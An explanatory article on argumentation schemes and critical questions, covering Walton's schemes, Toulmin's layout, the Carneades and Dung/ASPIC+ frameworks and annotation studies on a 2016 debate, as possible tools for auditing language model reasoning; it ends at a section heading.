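# Argumentation schemes and critical questions as a way to structure, audit and grade language model reasoning

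## What are argumentation schemes and critical questions?

An argumentation scheme is a named pattern of everyday argument, such as the appeal to expert opinion or the argument from cause to effect. It consists of typical premises and a conclusion that they support but do not guarantee. Scholars attach a short list of critical questions to each scheme, and the answers show whether a particular argument of that kind holds up. Philosophers and teachers of reasoning drew up these lists for people to use on editorials, courtroom testimony and one another's opinions. More recently, researchers have tried using the questions to help structure, audit or grade the reasoning of language models.

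### Informal logic and defeasible arguments

Argumentation schemes belong to informal logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* entry describes as the study of reasoning in "real-life" settings, from public debate and personal exchanges to law and medicine. The name "informal logic" caught on in the 1970s, largely through Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair of the University of Windsor. Teachers in the Vietnam War years wanted courses on the arguments their students met in newspapers and political speeches, and formal logic was little help. Formal logicians call an argument deductively valid when its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, a standard that few everyday arguments meet.

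*Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) gives the example of two hikers on a trail in Banff. One of them points to some tracks and says that they look like bear tracks, so a bear must have passed. The hiker would have to withdraw this conclusion on learning that pranksters had planted the tracks, but the original reasoning would still have been sensible. Such an argument is defeasible, meaning that it is acceptable for now but may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Deductively valid arguments are not defeasible, because they stay valid whatever premises are added.

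Most ordinary arguments are defeasible because they rest on generalisations that have exceptions, and because people usually have to decide before all the evidence is in. Walton and colleagues place these arguments in a third category, beside deductive arguments and inductive ones, such as drawing a statistical conclusion from a set of data. The hiker has no figures on how often such tracks come from real bears, but can draw a tentative conclusion without them.

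Some informal logicians see no need for a third category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would add an unstated premise, in this case "if the tracks look like a bear's, a bear has passed". This makes the argument deductively valid and moves all the doubt into the new premise. It is less helpful for testing the argument, because the new premise doesn't indicate which exceptions to look for.

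*Argumentation Schemes* (Macagno, Walton and Reed, 2017) reports a practical defence, by Walton and Giovanni Sartor, of accepting conclusions that the premises do not guarantee. They argue that people serve their goals better by reasoning with a scheme than without one, particularly when waiting for more evidence takes time and money. This justifies schemes as a general policy but doesn't show whether any particular use of a scheme is good, which critical questions are meant to settle.

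An argument's pattern does not settle whether the argument is good, and this point also changed how logicians treat fallacies. Textbooks long listed the appeal to authority as a fallacy, yet courts need ballistics and DNA experts. The personal attack has a similar history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a speaker in a Danish television debate who told viewers to ignore an opponent of the state church because the opponent was acting "for his own personal sake". This attacks the person, but a conflict of interest is a fair reason for caution.

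### The appeal to expert opinion

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, sets out the scheme for argument from expert opinion. Lightly reworded, it runs:

- Major premise: source E is an expert in a subject domain S, and proposition A belongs to S.
- Minor premise: E asserts that A is true.
- Conclusion: A is true.

The conclusion is more tentative than it sounds. Walton's first version, from 1989, had the conclusion that A "may plausibly be taken to be true", which is closer to what the premises can support.

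To instantiate the scheme is to replace its letters with the people, claims and events of an actual argument. Suppose someone says, "The bridge is safe to reopen, because Dr Lee, a structural engineer, says so." Here E is Dr Lee, S is structural engineering, and A is the proposition that the bridge is safe to reopen. The major premise also requires that the safety of reopening this bridge be a matter for structural engineers, which the speaker didn't say. Instantiation brings out this unstated assumption, which may well be false if the danger comes from the river washing out the ground beneath the piers.

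Walton's six critical questions then apply as follows.

| Question | General wording | Applied to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is E as an expert source? | What are Dr Lee's qualifications and record? |
| Field | Is E an expert in the field F that A is in? | Does Dr Lee work on bridges, or only on buildings? |
| Opinion | What did E assert that implies A? | Did Dr Lee say "safe to reopen", or only that the deck repairs are complete? |
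| Trustworthiness | Is E personally reliable as a source? | Is Dr Lee honest, and does Dr Lee's firm profit from the reopening? |
| Consistency | Is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Do other engineers who know the bridge agree? |
| Backup evidence | Is E's assertion based on evidence? | Did Dr Lee inspect the bridge, or only read old drawings? |

Some of these questions are closely related. Walton separates expertise from trustworthiness because the word "credible" covers both, although an engineer can have either quality without the other. But under the expertise question he lists three sub-questions that would fit better under trustworthiness: whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious.

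The field question catches a common error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a student essay that argues against stockpiling nuclear weapons because Einstein warned of the destruction that would follow. Einstein was a great physicist, but this did not make him an expert on the social and political issues that nuclear weapons raise. The consistency question also counts against the essay, since experts on military matters disagreed with him.

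Critical questions arise in a dialogue between a proponent, who makes the argument, and a respondent, who may challenge it. A respondent who accepts the premises must either accept the conclusion provisionally or ask a critical question. Walton holds that asking one suspends the argument until the proponent answers adequately. The argument then stands until the next question, and each good answer strengthens it. Anyone turning the questions into a formal procedure must decide whether a bare question should always suspend the argument, or whether a respondent who hints that Dr Lee is dishonest must first give some evidence.

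The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that the appeal to experts is a weak form of argument even when its premises are true, and cited studies in which experts did only slightly better than chance. David Freedman reported in a 2010 book that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong. Walton replies that Mizrahi used a stripped-down scheme, "Expert E says that A, therefore A", which leaves out everything the critical questions test. This is a fair point about the form of the argument, but it doesn't answer the evidence about experts' accuracy. Where the experts in a field do little better than chance, an appeal to one of them can pass all six critical questions and still be weak, unless whoever asks about expertise also checks the field's track record.

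### How the questions change with the pattern

Practical reasoning is the scheme for arguments from a goal to an action, such as "The council wants ambulances to reach the hospital sooner. Reopening the bridge would achieve this. So the council should reopen the bridge." The relevant critical questions are whether a temporary crossing would serve the goal better, whether reopening the bridge would conflict with the council's other goals, and what side effects it would have. Questions about credentials don't apply, because the argument doesn't rely on an expert.

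In Macagno and colleagues' version of argument from cause to effect, the first premise is that if one event occurs, another generally will or might occur. The second premise is that the first event occurs in this case, and the conclusion is that the other will or might occur. For example, "Heavy lorries widen the cracks in old concrete. Heavy lorries will use the bridge once it reopens. So the cracks will widen." A critic will ask how strong the causal generalisation is, what evidence there is for it, and whether anything could interfere, such as a weight limit or new steel plates under the deck.

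A general instruction to "check whether the reasons support the conclusion" would fit all three arguments about the bridge. A scheme gives the reader questions specific to one kind of argument, so somebody who mislabels the argument about lorries as an appeal to authority will ask the wrong ones.

### Rebutting and undercutting objections

An objection can succeed without showing that the conclusion is false. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to deny the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the link from premises to conclusion. Walton explains the distinction with Pollock's own example. An object looks red to an observer, who concludes that it is red. The observer then learns that a red light is shining on it. This is an undercutting defeater because the object's appearance no longer supports the conclusion. It gives no reason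 to think that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red under red light.

In the bridge example, a load test report showing that the deck sagged past its permitted limit would be a rebutting objection, because it is evidence that the bridge is unsafe, whatever Dr Lee says. News that Dr Lee's firm earns a bonus if the bridge reopens this month would be an undercutting objection. It makes Dr Lee's word a poor reason to believe the bridge is safe, but gives no information about the bridge itself.

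Critical questions can lead to either kind of objection. The questions about trustworthiness and backup evidence mostly concern the link between the premises and the conclusion. The consistency question may turn up a second engineer who says the bridge is not safe, which is a rebuttal. Other questions simply test a premise. If Dr Lee turns out to be an accountant, the major premise is false and the argument fails.

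Real disputes mix these effects. Walton discusses a statue of a standing youth that the J. Paul Getty Museum bought in 1985 as an ancient Greek work. Stanley Margolis, a geologist, found that magnesium had leached out of its surface and concluded that this must have taken many centuries, so no forger could have made the statue. Miriam Kastner, a marine chemist, later produced the same kind of change in a laboratory. Her result rebutted the claim that a forger could not have made the statue, but it only removed one reason for thinking the statue was genuine. The museum labelled it "Greek, about 530 BC, or modern forgery".

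A failed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, so a checker has to judge the two separately. After a successful undercutting objection, the checker should usually suspend judgement about the conclusion and look for other evidence.

### Toulmin's single layout

A catalogue of patterns is not the only way to analyse everyday arguments. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed one layout for arguments in every field. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through its six parts with Toulmin's best-known example:

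- Claim: Harry is a British subject.
- Datum: Harry was born in Bermuda.
- Warrant, the general rule that connects datum and claim: a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.
- Qualifier, which marks the strength of the step: "presumably".
- Backing, which shows why the warrant holds: the statutes on nationality.
- Rebuttal, the conditions of exception: Harry's parents were aliens, or Harry has become a naturalised American.

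Toulmin's term "rebuttal" can be confusing because it covers both circumstances that set the warrant aside and circumstances that defeat the conclusion. It therefore includes much of what Pollock would call undercutting.

The bridge argument fits the layout. Its claim is that the bridge is safe to reopen, its datum is Dr Lee's statement, and its warrant is that structural engineers are generally right about bridges. The process by which engineers qualify could serve as backing. The qualifier could be "presumably", and the rebuttal might be that Dr Lee never inspected the bridge.

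Hitchcock and Verheij's *Introduction* (2006) to a volume of essays on Toulmin's model matches the model's parts to questions a doubter would ask: "What have you got to go on?" for the data, "How do you get there?" for the warrant, and "Why do you think that?" for the backing. These questions are the same whether the argument is about Harry's nationality, the bridge or the classification of whales. Toulmin held that standards of argument differ from field to field, but he located the difference in the backing, which may be a statute, a system of taxonomy or a set of statistics. His layout has no list of questions specific to a type of argument. It has a place for exceptions, but the analyst must think of them unaided, whereas a scheme for expert opinion already lists the likely ones.

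A catalogue of schemes helps only with arguments that match one of its entries, whereas Toulmin's layout applies to any argument. Toulmin himself later moved some way towards a catalogue. Macagno and colleagues recount that he sorted arguments into nine general classes, including authority, analogy, sign and cause, in a 1984 textbook with Richard Rieke and Allan Janik. According to Verheij (2001), in *Evaluating arguments based on Toulmin's scheme*, Toulmin did not discuss how to decide whether a Toulmin-style argument succeeds, so others had to develop formal methods for doing so.

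### From Aristotle's topics to the modern catalogue

Catalogues of argument patterns are far older than Toulmin. In the *Topics* and the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle collected *topoi*, or topics, which are general principles from which a speaker could draw the premises of an argument. One example is that if doing greater injustice is a greater evil, then doing injustice is an evil. Macagno and colleagues trace the tradition through Cicero, who reduced the list to twenty, to Boethius and the medieval logicians. It faded during the Enlightenment, when only deduction and reasoning about chance came to be considered rational. Macagno and colleagues acknowledge that most of Aristotle's topics look little like modern schemes. The present format comes from Arthur Hastings, who stated the premises and conclusion of each pattern in his 1963 doctoral thesis at Northwestern University, expressed one premise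 as a Toulmin warrant and added a set of critical questions. Hardly anyone used the format for many years. Walton published some twenty-six schemes in it in 1996, and in 2008 Walton and colleagues brought together sixty-five, nearly all from existing literature. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) observes that Walton's approach has since become the most influential one in computer science and AI, but treats the known set of schemes as unfinished. How much of real argument the set covers is an empirical question.

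### The four steps of a check

*Using Argument Schemes As A Method Of Informal Logic* (2010) identifies two assumptions behind using schemes to evaluate arguments. It assumes that there is a justifiable way to sort arguments into kinds, and that each kind has its own standard that good arguments of that kind should meet. If both assumptions hold, a person or program checking an argument has four things to do.

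1. Identify the scheme. The checker decides that the remark about Dr Lee is an appeal to expert opinion. This is not always clear-cut, and Macagno and colleagues acknowledge real cases in which two schemes seem to fit the same argument.
2. Instantiate it. The checker fills in the expert, the domain and the proposition, and supplies any premise that the speaker left out. Sometimes a blank stays empty. In political argument and news magazines, Walton notes, writers often appeal to "experts" whom they never name.
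3. Ask the questions. The checker turns the general wording into questions about Dr Lee and this bridge, and picks out those that matter most. The six in the table are only the basic ones.
4. Judge the answers. The checker decides whether each answer is adequate, and whether a bad one undercuts the argument or counts against the conclusion itself.

With only the sentence about Dr Lee and a copy of the catalogue, a careful reader can name the scheme, fill in the blanks and write good questions. The last step, answering those questions, requires facts that neither source contains, such as whether Dr Lee inspected the bridge and whether other engineers agree.

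## How can critical questions be turned into a checking procedure?

A checker needs a rule for whether a critical question suspends an argument when the person asking gives no grounds for doubt, as when a resident simply asks whether Dr Lee is honest. Theorists have defended both answers, and later models let some questions suspend the argument without grounds but not others.

### What asking a question does

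Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, describe two rules for when a critical question places the burden of proof on an argument's proponent, who must then supply evidence or lose the point. Under the shifting burden theory, asking the question is enough, while under the backup evidence theory, the respondent must first give some grounds for it.

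Neither rule works for every question. If asking a question without evidence is always enough to defeat an argument, a respondent can defeat any appeal to an expert by reading out the list. If respondents must always back their questions with evidence, the argument about the bridge can stand without anyone showing that Dr Lee inspected it, because the resident has no access to the inspection records.

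Walton and Godden (2005), in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, find that whether a critical question needs backing depends partly on how it is asked. A critic of the council's plan might ask, "Is there another way to get ambulances to the hospital sooner?" If the critic is only probing, the council can restore its argument by replying that it knows of none and inviting the critic to name one. If the critic means that there is another way, the question contains an assertion, and the critic has to back it, for instance by describing a temporary crossing.

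Walton and Godden also hold that the questioner must show that an answer is unsatisfactory, rather than the proponent having to show that it is satisfactory. This stops a dispute from going on forever, but it makes the procedure depend on an alert questioner. An assurance that Dr Lee "followed the usual process" would restore the argument unless somebody challenged it. A checker working alone on a finished text has to make such challenges itself. Gordon and colleagues allow for this, since they treat proponent and respondent as roles that a single agent can switch between.

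### Carneades: a burden of proof for each question

Gordon and colleagues settle the dispute question by question. Their model, Carneades, which they also built as a working program, turns critical questions into additional premises of the argument. It has three types of premise:

- An ordinary premise needs support from the start, even if nobody challenges it.
- An assumption holds until someone questions it. The proponent must then support it.
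- An exception counts against the argument only once the respondent has supported it.

Applied to the bridge, their version of the scheme for expert opinion looks like this.

| Statement | Type | Effect of a bare question |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Lee is an expert in a field that covers the safety of the bridge | Ordinary premise | None, since the proponent must support it anyway |
| Dr Lee asserts that the bridge is safe to reopen | Ordinary premise | None, since the proponent must support it anyway |
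| Dr Lee is a credible expert | Assumption | The argument fails until the proponent supports it |
| Dr Lee's opinion rests on evidence | Assumption | The argument fails until the proponent supports it |
| Dr Lee is not reliable | Exception | None until the respondent gives evidence |
| Other experts disagree | Exception | None until the respondent gives evidence |

Walton's questions about field and opinion have no separate rows because they ask whether the ordinary premises are true. Bart Verheij had argued that such questions are redundant. Gordon and colleagues reply that someone must still decide whether a premise counts as accepted when nobody questions it. In Dutch civil law, a plaintiff who claims that a contract exists must bring evidence of an offer and an acceptance even if the defendant says nothing. Once the plaintiff has done so, the court must accept any factual claims the defendant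 does not question.

Gordon and colleagues make trustworthiness an exception because a critic can produce an instance of dishonesty more easily than a proponent can prove there has never been one. They hold that the burden should generally fall on whoever has better access to the evidence, and they call the choice of premise type a "policy issue". By the same principle, a designer could reasonably make "Dr Lee has no financial stake in the reopening" an assumption instead if the council hired Dr Lee, because the council has the contract and the resident doesn't.

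The premise types determine who must bring evidence. For how much is enough, Carneades assigns each statement a proof standard. Gordon and colleagues call an argument defensible when all its premises hold, and they define three standards in these terms:

- Scintilla of evidence: at least one defensible argument supports the statement.
- Best argument: some defensible argument for the statement outranks every defensible argument against it.
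- Dialectical validity: at least one defensible argument supports the statement and no defensible argument opposes it.

Suppose Dr Lee calls the bridge safe, a load test suggests that it is not, and both arguments are defensible. Under the scintilla of evidence standard, "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" both pass. Under dialectical validity, both fail. Under best argument, the claim whose argument the checker ranks higher passes, and if the arguments tie, neither claim passes.

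A murder trial in the paper shows how the standard can change the outcome. The prosecution has established killing and malice. A defence witness testifies that the victim attacked the defendant with a knife, and a prosecution witness testifies that the defendant had time to run away. If neither testimony outranks the other, the claim of self-defence stands in a criminal court, where the prosecution must persuade the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. The claim would fail on the same evidence in a civil court, where the defendant would have to persuade the court that it was true.

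Gordon and colleagues prove that once someone has fixed the premise types, the standards and the ranking of arguments, every statement gets exactly one verdict without further interpretation, either acceptable or not acceptable. Their proof excludes circular sets of arguments.

### Dung's graphs of arguments and attacks

Other systems compute verdicts from a simpler model. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) traces the field of computational argumentation back to Pollock and to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) ignores the content of arguments and considers only which ones attack which. His argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. Drawn as a graph, it has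 a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

Dung calls an argument A acceptable with respect to a set of arguments S if S contains an attacker of every argument that attacks A. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S. A cautious reasoner starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly. For a finite graph, this amounts to the following procedure:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
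2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

The accepted arguments form what Dung calls the grounded extension. He illustrates this with two people whose countries are at war. One says that negotiation is impossible because the other's government does not recognise his. The other replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise his either. These two arguments attack each other, and if the exchange stopped there, the procedure would accept neither. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it. Nothing attacks this last argument, so the procedure accepts it, rejects the reply and accepts the opening argument.

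Dung sums up the principle with the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The example also shows a limit of the procedure, which accepts the charge of terrorism because nobody answered it, whether or not the charge is true.

Some conflicts between arguments remain unresolved. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests he was not. The two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, which are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. The Nixon example has two, each containing one of the arguments. The grounded extension is the safer choice for an audit because it leaves out arguments whose conflicts are unresolved.

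### Building the graph with ASPIC+

Dung's framework takes arguments and the attacks between them as given, while ASPIC+ constructs both from premises and rules. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) explains the process step by step. The user supplies premises, some certain and some open to attack, and two kinds of rules. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, while a defeasible rule gives only presumptive support. Chaining the rules together produces arguments, and comparing the arguments' contents shows where they conflict.

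Modgil and Prakken treat schemes as defeasible rules and critical questions as pointers to possible counterarguments. In a slightly simplified version of their notation, the appeal to Dr Lee would be:

Expert(Lee, safe), Says(Lee, safe) ⇒ safe

ASPIC+ also has undermining attacks, which deny a premise, in addition to rebutting and undercutting attacks. Each use of a defeasible rule has its own name, so an undercutting attack on the appeal to Dr Lee doesn't affect an appeal to another engineer. Strict rules can't be undercut and their conclusions can't be rebutted, so a critic who rejects such a conclusion has to attack a premise or an earlier defeasible step that led to it.

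Before building the Dung graph, ASPIC+ compares the strength of the conflicting arguments. An undermining or rebutting attack succeeds unless its target is stronger, while an undercutting attack always succeeds. The successful attacks become the graph's arrows, and the procedure above determines which arguments to accept.

The user also has to specify what makes one argument stronger than another, because this choice can reverse the conclusion. Modgil and Prakken show this with two pairs of arguments that have exactly the same structure. In the first pair, one argument is that a man snores in a university library, so he is misbehaving, so the library may deny him access. The opposing argument is that he is a professor, so the library may not deny him access. In the second pair, one argument is that someone was born in Scotland, so he is Scottish, so he likes whisky. The opposing argument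 is that he is a fitness lover, so he does not like whisky. One method compares only the last defeasible steps of the arguments, and another compares all their uncertain parts. With the rankings that Modgil and Prakken assume, the last-step comparison supports the conclusions that the library may deny the professor access and that the Scot likes whisky, and the other comparison reverses both results. They report that the last-step comparison seems to suit legal reasoning, whereas the other seems to suit the whisky case. Since the two pairs have the same structure, a program can't choose the appropriate comparison from the shape of the graph.

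### The bridge argument, move by move

Three arguments are enough to show the whole procedure:

- A: Dr Lee, a structural engineer, says that the bridge is safe to reopen. So it is safe.
- B: A newspaper reports that Dr Lee's firm earns a bonus if the bridge reopens this month. So the firm has a stake in the outcome, and Dr Lee's word is not a sound basis for the conclusion.
- C: The signed contract provides for a flat fee. So there is no bonus.

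B undercuts A, and C rebuts the claim that there is a bonus, which is an intermediate step in B. Suppose the checker ranks the signed contract above the newspaper report.

| Move | Attacks that succeed | Arguments accepted | Status of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection | None | A | Accepted |
| Charge of bias | B on A | B | Rejected |
| Reply to the charge | B on A, C on B | A and C | Accepted again |

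After the charge of bias, the graph contains no accepted argument that the bridge is safe and none that it is unsafe. The reply restores A by removing the reason for distrusting Dr Lee, without adding any evidence about the bridge.

The result changes if the checker cannot rank the contract against the newspaper. C and the newspaper's claim about the bonus then defeat each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. B is not accepted, but no accepted argument defeats it, so A is not accepted either. Carneades, with the best argument standard for every statement, accepts A in the same tie, because whoever alleges the bonus has failed to prove it and the charge of bias therefore fails.

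Logicians disagree about which of these outcomes is right. Gordon and colleagues report David Makinson and Karl Schlechta's view that an argument caught in an unresolved conflict becomes a "zombie", not alive but still able to interfere. Gordon and colleagues defend their own model by arguing that a party who has not met the burden of proof has lost the point. The outcome also depends on the proof standard. If a scintilla of evidence were enough to establish the bonus, the newspaper report would suffice and A would stay rejected even after the council produced the contract.

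The designer of a checking procedure must decide how to handle a critical question asked without evidence. A Dung graph contains only arguments, and "Is Dr Lee honest?" is not an argument. Castagna and colleagues describe critical questions in work on AI as "rendered as attacking arguments". If a program adds an attacker to the graph whenever someone asks a question, it applies the shifting burden theory to every question, perhaps without its designer noticing. Carneades avoids this because the question about honesty has no effect until someone provides evidence.

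All these systems give a yes-or-no status, but a small bonus might only make Dr Lee's word less persuasive. *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes a probabilistic alternative in which every attack lowers the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a checker thought the bridge 70% likely to be safe before hearing from Dr Lee and 95% likely afterwards. An undercutting attack would return the figure to 70%, and a rebutting attack would take it lower still. A minor conflict of interest could leave it at 85%. This is closer to how people weigh a biased witness, but the checker has to find defensible numbers, which critical questions do not provide.

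### What a program can verify

A program can do some of this work. Given the scheme, it can verify that someone has asked every question on the scheme's list and recorded an answer to each. It can also recompute the status of every argument from the graph. Castagna and colleagues list more than a dozen programs that do this, including ASPARTIX, which takes a graph as input and returns the sets of arguments that can be accepted together. Two people who run such a program on the same graph under the same rules will get the same result.

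Checking that every critical question has an answer does not establish that the answers are true or sufficient. *The Devil is in the Framework* (2022) treats the answers to Walton's six questions as additional premises, and gives the example of a medical expert who asserts that COVID-19 vaccines are not safe. The answers might show that the expert is a credible vaccinologist who asserted exactly that, or a paediatrician who has no evidence, contradicts other experts and said only that she was not sure about children. Either set of six answers would pass a check that looks only for missing ones.

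The procedure also depends on judgments made before any computation starts. Somebody has to decide that the argument is an appeal to expert opinion, that the bonus really undercuts it and that a contract outranks a newspaper. Objections that nobody enters have no effect on the result, so a checker could make argument A succeed by leaving out the charge of bias. Gordon and colleagues claim only that their model lets anyone check whether a decision is justified "given the arguments made and the applicable proof standards". In a criminal trial, they leave the relative strength of the testimony to the jury.

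A proof checker such as Lean offers a much stronger guarantee. Lean tests each step of a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, against fixed rules of inference. As Modgil and Prakken explain, nobody can attack the grounds or the inferences of a proof from the axioms of arithmetic. Users still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. Once they are satisfied that it does, a successful check settles the theorem, and no later discovery will overturn it.

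A successful check of the bridge argument shows only that the verdict follows from the information entered. If the council had forged the contract, the table above would look the same. Even with honest entries, a new report could later reverse the verdict without showing any error in the original computation.

### Can a list of questions be complete?

A program can confirm that somebody has asked every question on a list, but the list may omit a question that matters. Walton and Godden say that a scheme's critical questions are not exhaustive. An argument can survive all of them and still fail, and its conclusion can be false for reasons unrelated to the argument. Since new information can always defeat a defeasible argument, they conclude that an evaluation can be complete only relative to a given body of information, and that questioning should stay open until the dialogue closes.

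Godden and Walton (2007) derive critical questions from three general standards for good arguments: the premises should be relevant, acceptable and sufficient for the conclusion. These standards explain why a list contains the questions it does, and a critic can use them to look for missing ones.

The philosophers Shiyang Yu and Frank Zenker went further in 2020 and proposed a single list for every scheme. Starting from Toulmin's layout, they reasoned that a critic can attack an argument only on its premises, its inference or its conclusion. Their three main questions ask whether the data are correct, whether "if the data, then the claim" is correct, and whether the claim is correct. More specific questions follow, with instructions on when to stop. In outline, and applied to Dr Lee, the procedure runs:

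1. Did Dr Lee, a structural engineer, really say that the bridge is safe to reopen? If not, or if the answer is unclear, the argument fails.
2. What category does the case belong to, and what connects that category with the claim? Here the category might be statements by engineers about bridges, and the connection that such statements are usually true. If no clear answer is available, the argument fails.
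3. Does the connection hold without exception? If so, the argument succeeds.
4. If not, is this case an exception? A yes defeats the argument and a no establishes it. If the answer is unclear, the checker goes on.
5. Are there other relevant data? If so, the checker adds them and starts again. If the answer is unclear, the argument fails.
6. If there are no more data, are there other arguments against the claim? If so, the checker weighs them against the arguments in favour. If not, the argument succeeds.

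This list is arguably complete as a classification. The charge of bias belongs under the fourth question, a false report of what Dr Lee said under the first, and a failed load test under the fifth or sixth. The list also specifies what a checker should do when an answer is unclear, which Walton's lists do not.

Yu and Zenker's list is less helpful for finding the faults because, as with Toulmin's layout, the checker still has to think of the exceptions. A checker who had never thought about bonuses could answer no in good faith, and the procedure would stop with a favourable verdict before reaching the question about arguments against the claim. To answer no with certainty, the checker would have to know every kind of exception, which a complete list was supposed to provide.

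They present the general list as a guide for working out questions for particular schemes. *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* (Hernández, 2023) argues instead that tying critical questions to schemes harms research. In the bridge argument, Walton's list prompts the checker to ask about Dr Lee's honesty and inspection records. The general list also prompts the checker to look for evidence that bears directly on the bridge, such as a load test.

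## Do the catalogues cover real arguments, and do people agree on the labels?

The first step in checking an argument is to identify its scheme. This works only if the catalogue has an entry for the argument and people agree on which entry fits. Visser and colleagues tested Walton's catalogue for both, using the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, held in September 2016.

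### Sixty schemes and one election debate

Four annotators had already divided the roughly 17,000-word transcript into statements and marked 505 inferences, where a speaker offers one statement as a reason for another. Two annotators trained in argument analysis then matched each inference to one of the 60 main schemes in the 2008 catalogue, or to "default inference" if none fitted. They found a scheme for 491 inferences (97%).

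Five schemes accounted for half of the inferences. Argument from example, which supports a claim by citing a case, occurred 81 times, followed by cause to effect (48), practical reasoning (45), argument from consequences (40) and argument from sign (38), as when a hiker infers a bear from its tracks. The ten most common schemes accounted for about three quarters of the inferences, and 22 of the 60 schemes never occurred. Argument from expert opinion, the usual textbook example, occurred three times.

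The mix of schemes also varied by speaker. Practical reasoning made up 17% of Clinton's arguments and 4% of Trump's, while personal attacks and charges of bias made up 15% of Trump's and 7% of Clinton's. A count from one debate is therefore a poor guide to which schemes will matter in other kinds of text, or even in a debate between two other people.

The annotators had help from a chart of yes-or-no questions, which Lawrence, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora*, set out in full. Clinton argued, for example, that people on the terrorist watch list should not be able to buy guns, since anyone too dangerous to fly is too dangerous to buy one. An annotator working through the chart would decide that:

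1. the argument does not depend on a source's opinion or character;
2. its conclusion concerns a course of action;
3. the reason for the action is something other than its outcome;
4. the argument compares the action directly with another one.

This leads to the label "practical reasoning from analogy". Visser and colleagues later rewrote the chart as a numbered list, the Argument Scheme Key, modelled on the keys biologists use to identify plants and animals. They hope people without special training will be able to use it, but they measured agreement between two trained annotators using the original chart.

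### How much agreement is 0.723?

Both annotators labelled a random sample of 10.2% of the inferences, which is about fifty. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.723. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions found in this debate, would agree on about 7% of the arguments. So a kappa of 0.723 means that the annotators chose the same scheme for roughly three in four arguments. This counts as "substantial" agreement on the usual scale, and is impressive with 60 labels to choose from. But the sample had only about fifty arguments, so the true kappa could easily be 0.1 higher or lower.

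It also leaves out disagreement from an earlier stage. The scheme annotators started from inferences that other people had marked, and agreement on that earlier analysis was lower, with a kappa of 0.610. Some of the 14 unclassified cases probably come from mistakes in it. For example, Trump remarked that his company was opening on Pennsylvania Avenue, next to the White House, "so" he would get to Pennsylvania Avenue one way or another. The earlier annotators took "so" to mark an inference, but the remark is hardly an argument. A checker that starts from raw text has to find the arguments as well as classify them, and can make mistakes at both stages.

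### The Periodic Table of Arguments

The debate also served to test a very different classification, the Periodic Table of Arguments, which Jean Wagemans of the University of Amsterdam designed to have a place for every possible argument. He combined three distinctions instead of collecting patterns from real texts. Visser, Lawrence and colleagues explain these distinctions with general formulas in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*.

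- **First-order or second-order.** In a second-order argument, the premise says something about the conclusion as a whole. The appeal to Dr Lee is second-order, because its premise is that Dr Lee asserts the conclusion. A first-order argument stays with the bridge itself.
- **Predicate or subject.** A predicate argument keeps the subject and changes what the speaker says about it: "The bridge is unsafe, because it sagged past its limit." A subject argument does the reverse: "This bridge is safe, because its twin downstream is safe."
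- **Types of statement.** The conclusion and the premise can each be a statement of fact, value or policy, which gives nine combinations.

There are 36 types (2 × 2 × 9). The annotators made each decision separately and then combined the results. Their kappa for the combined types was 0.689.

Kappa can be misleading on its own. For the separate decision between first-order and second-order arguments, it was only 0.658, although the annotators agreed in 98% of cases. Nearly every argument in the debate was first-order, so chance agreement was very high. For example, if one annotator labelled one of fifty arguments second-order, and the other labelled that one and one more, they would agree on 98% of the arguments, but chance agreement would be about 94% and kappa would be 0.658.

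The annotators could not place 85 of the 505 inferences (17%) in the table. An argument cannot be placed if any one of the decisions fails, and 73 inferences failed at the choice between subject and predicate. The table assumes complete sentences with a clear subject and predicate, but speakers in a live debate interrupt each other and abandon sentences halfway. It also assumes one premise for each conclusion, while the existing analysis of the debate allowed more. Visser and colleagues expect revised guidelines to reduce the number of unplaced inferences, partly because the original guidelines gave no instructions for second-order subject arguments.

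The Periodic Table, which was designed to be exhaustive, covered 83% of the inferences, while the list of Walton's schemes, which its compilers regard as unfinished, covered 97%. Much of the difference comes from strictness, as the Periodic Table allowed less leeway. Visser and colleagues explain that they sometimes had to apply Walton's schemes in "simplified, condensed or partial" form to fit the existing analysis.

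Even a failed classification in the table can help a checker. If the annotators have identified the premise as a statement of fact, the checker knows to ask whether it is correct, and if they have identified it as a statement of value, whether the audience shares that value.

### Fourteen schemes and a provincial election

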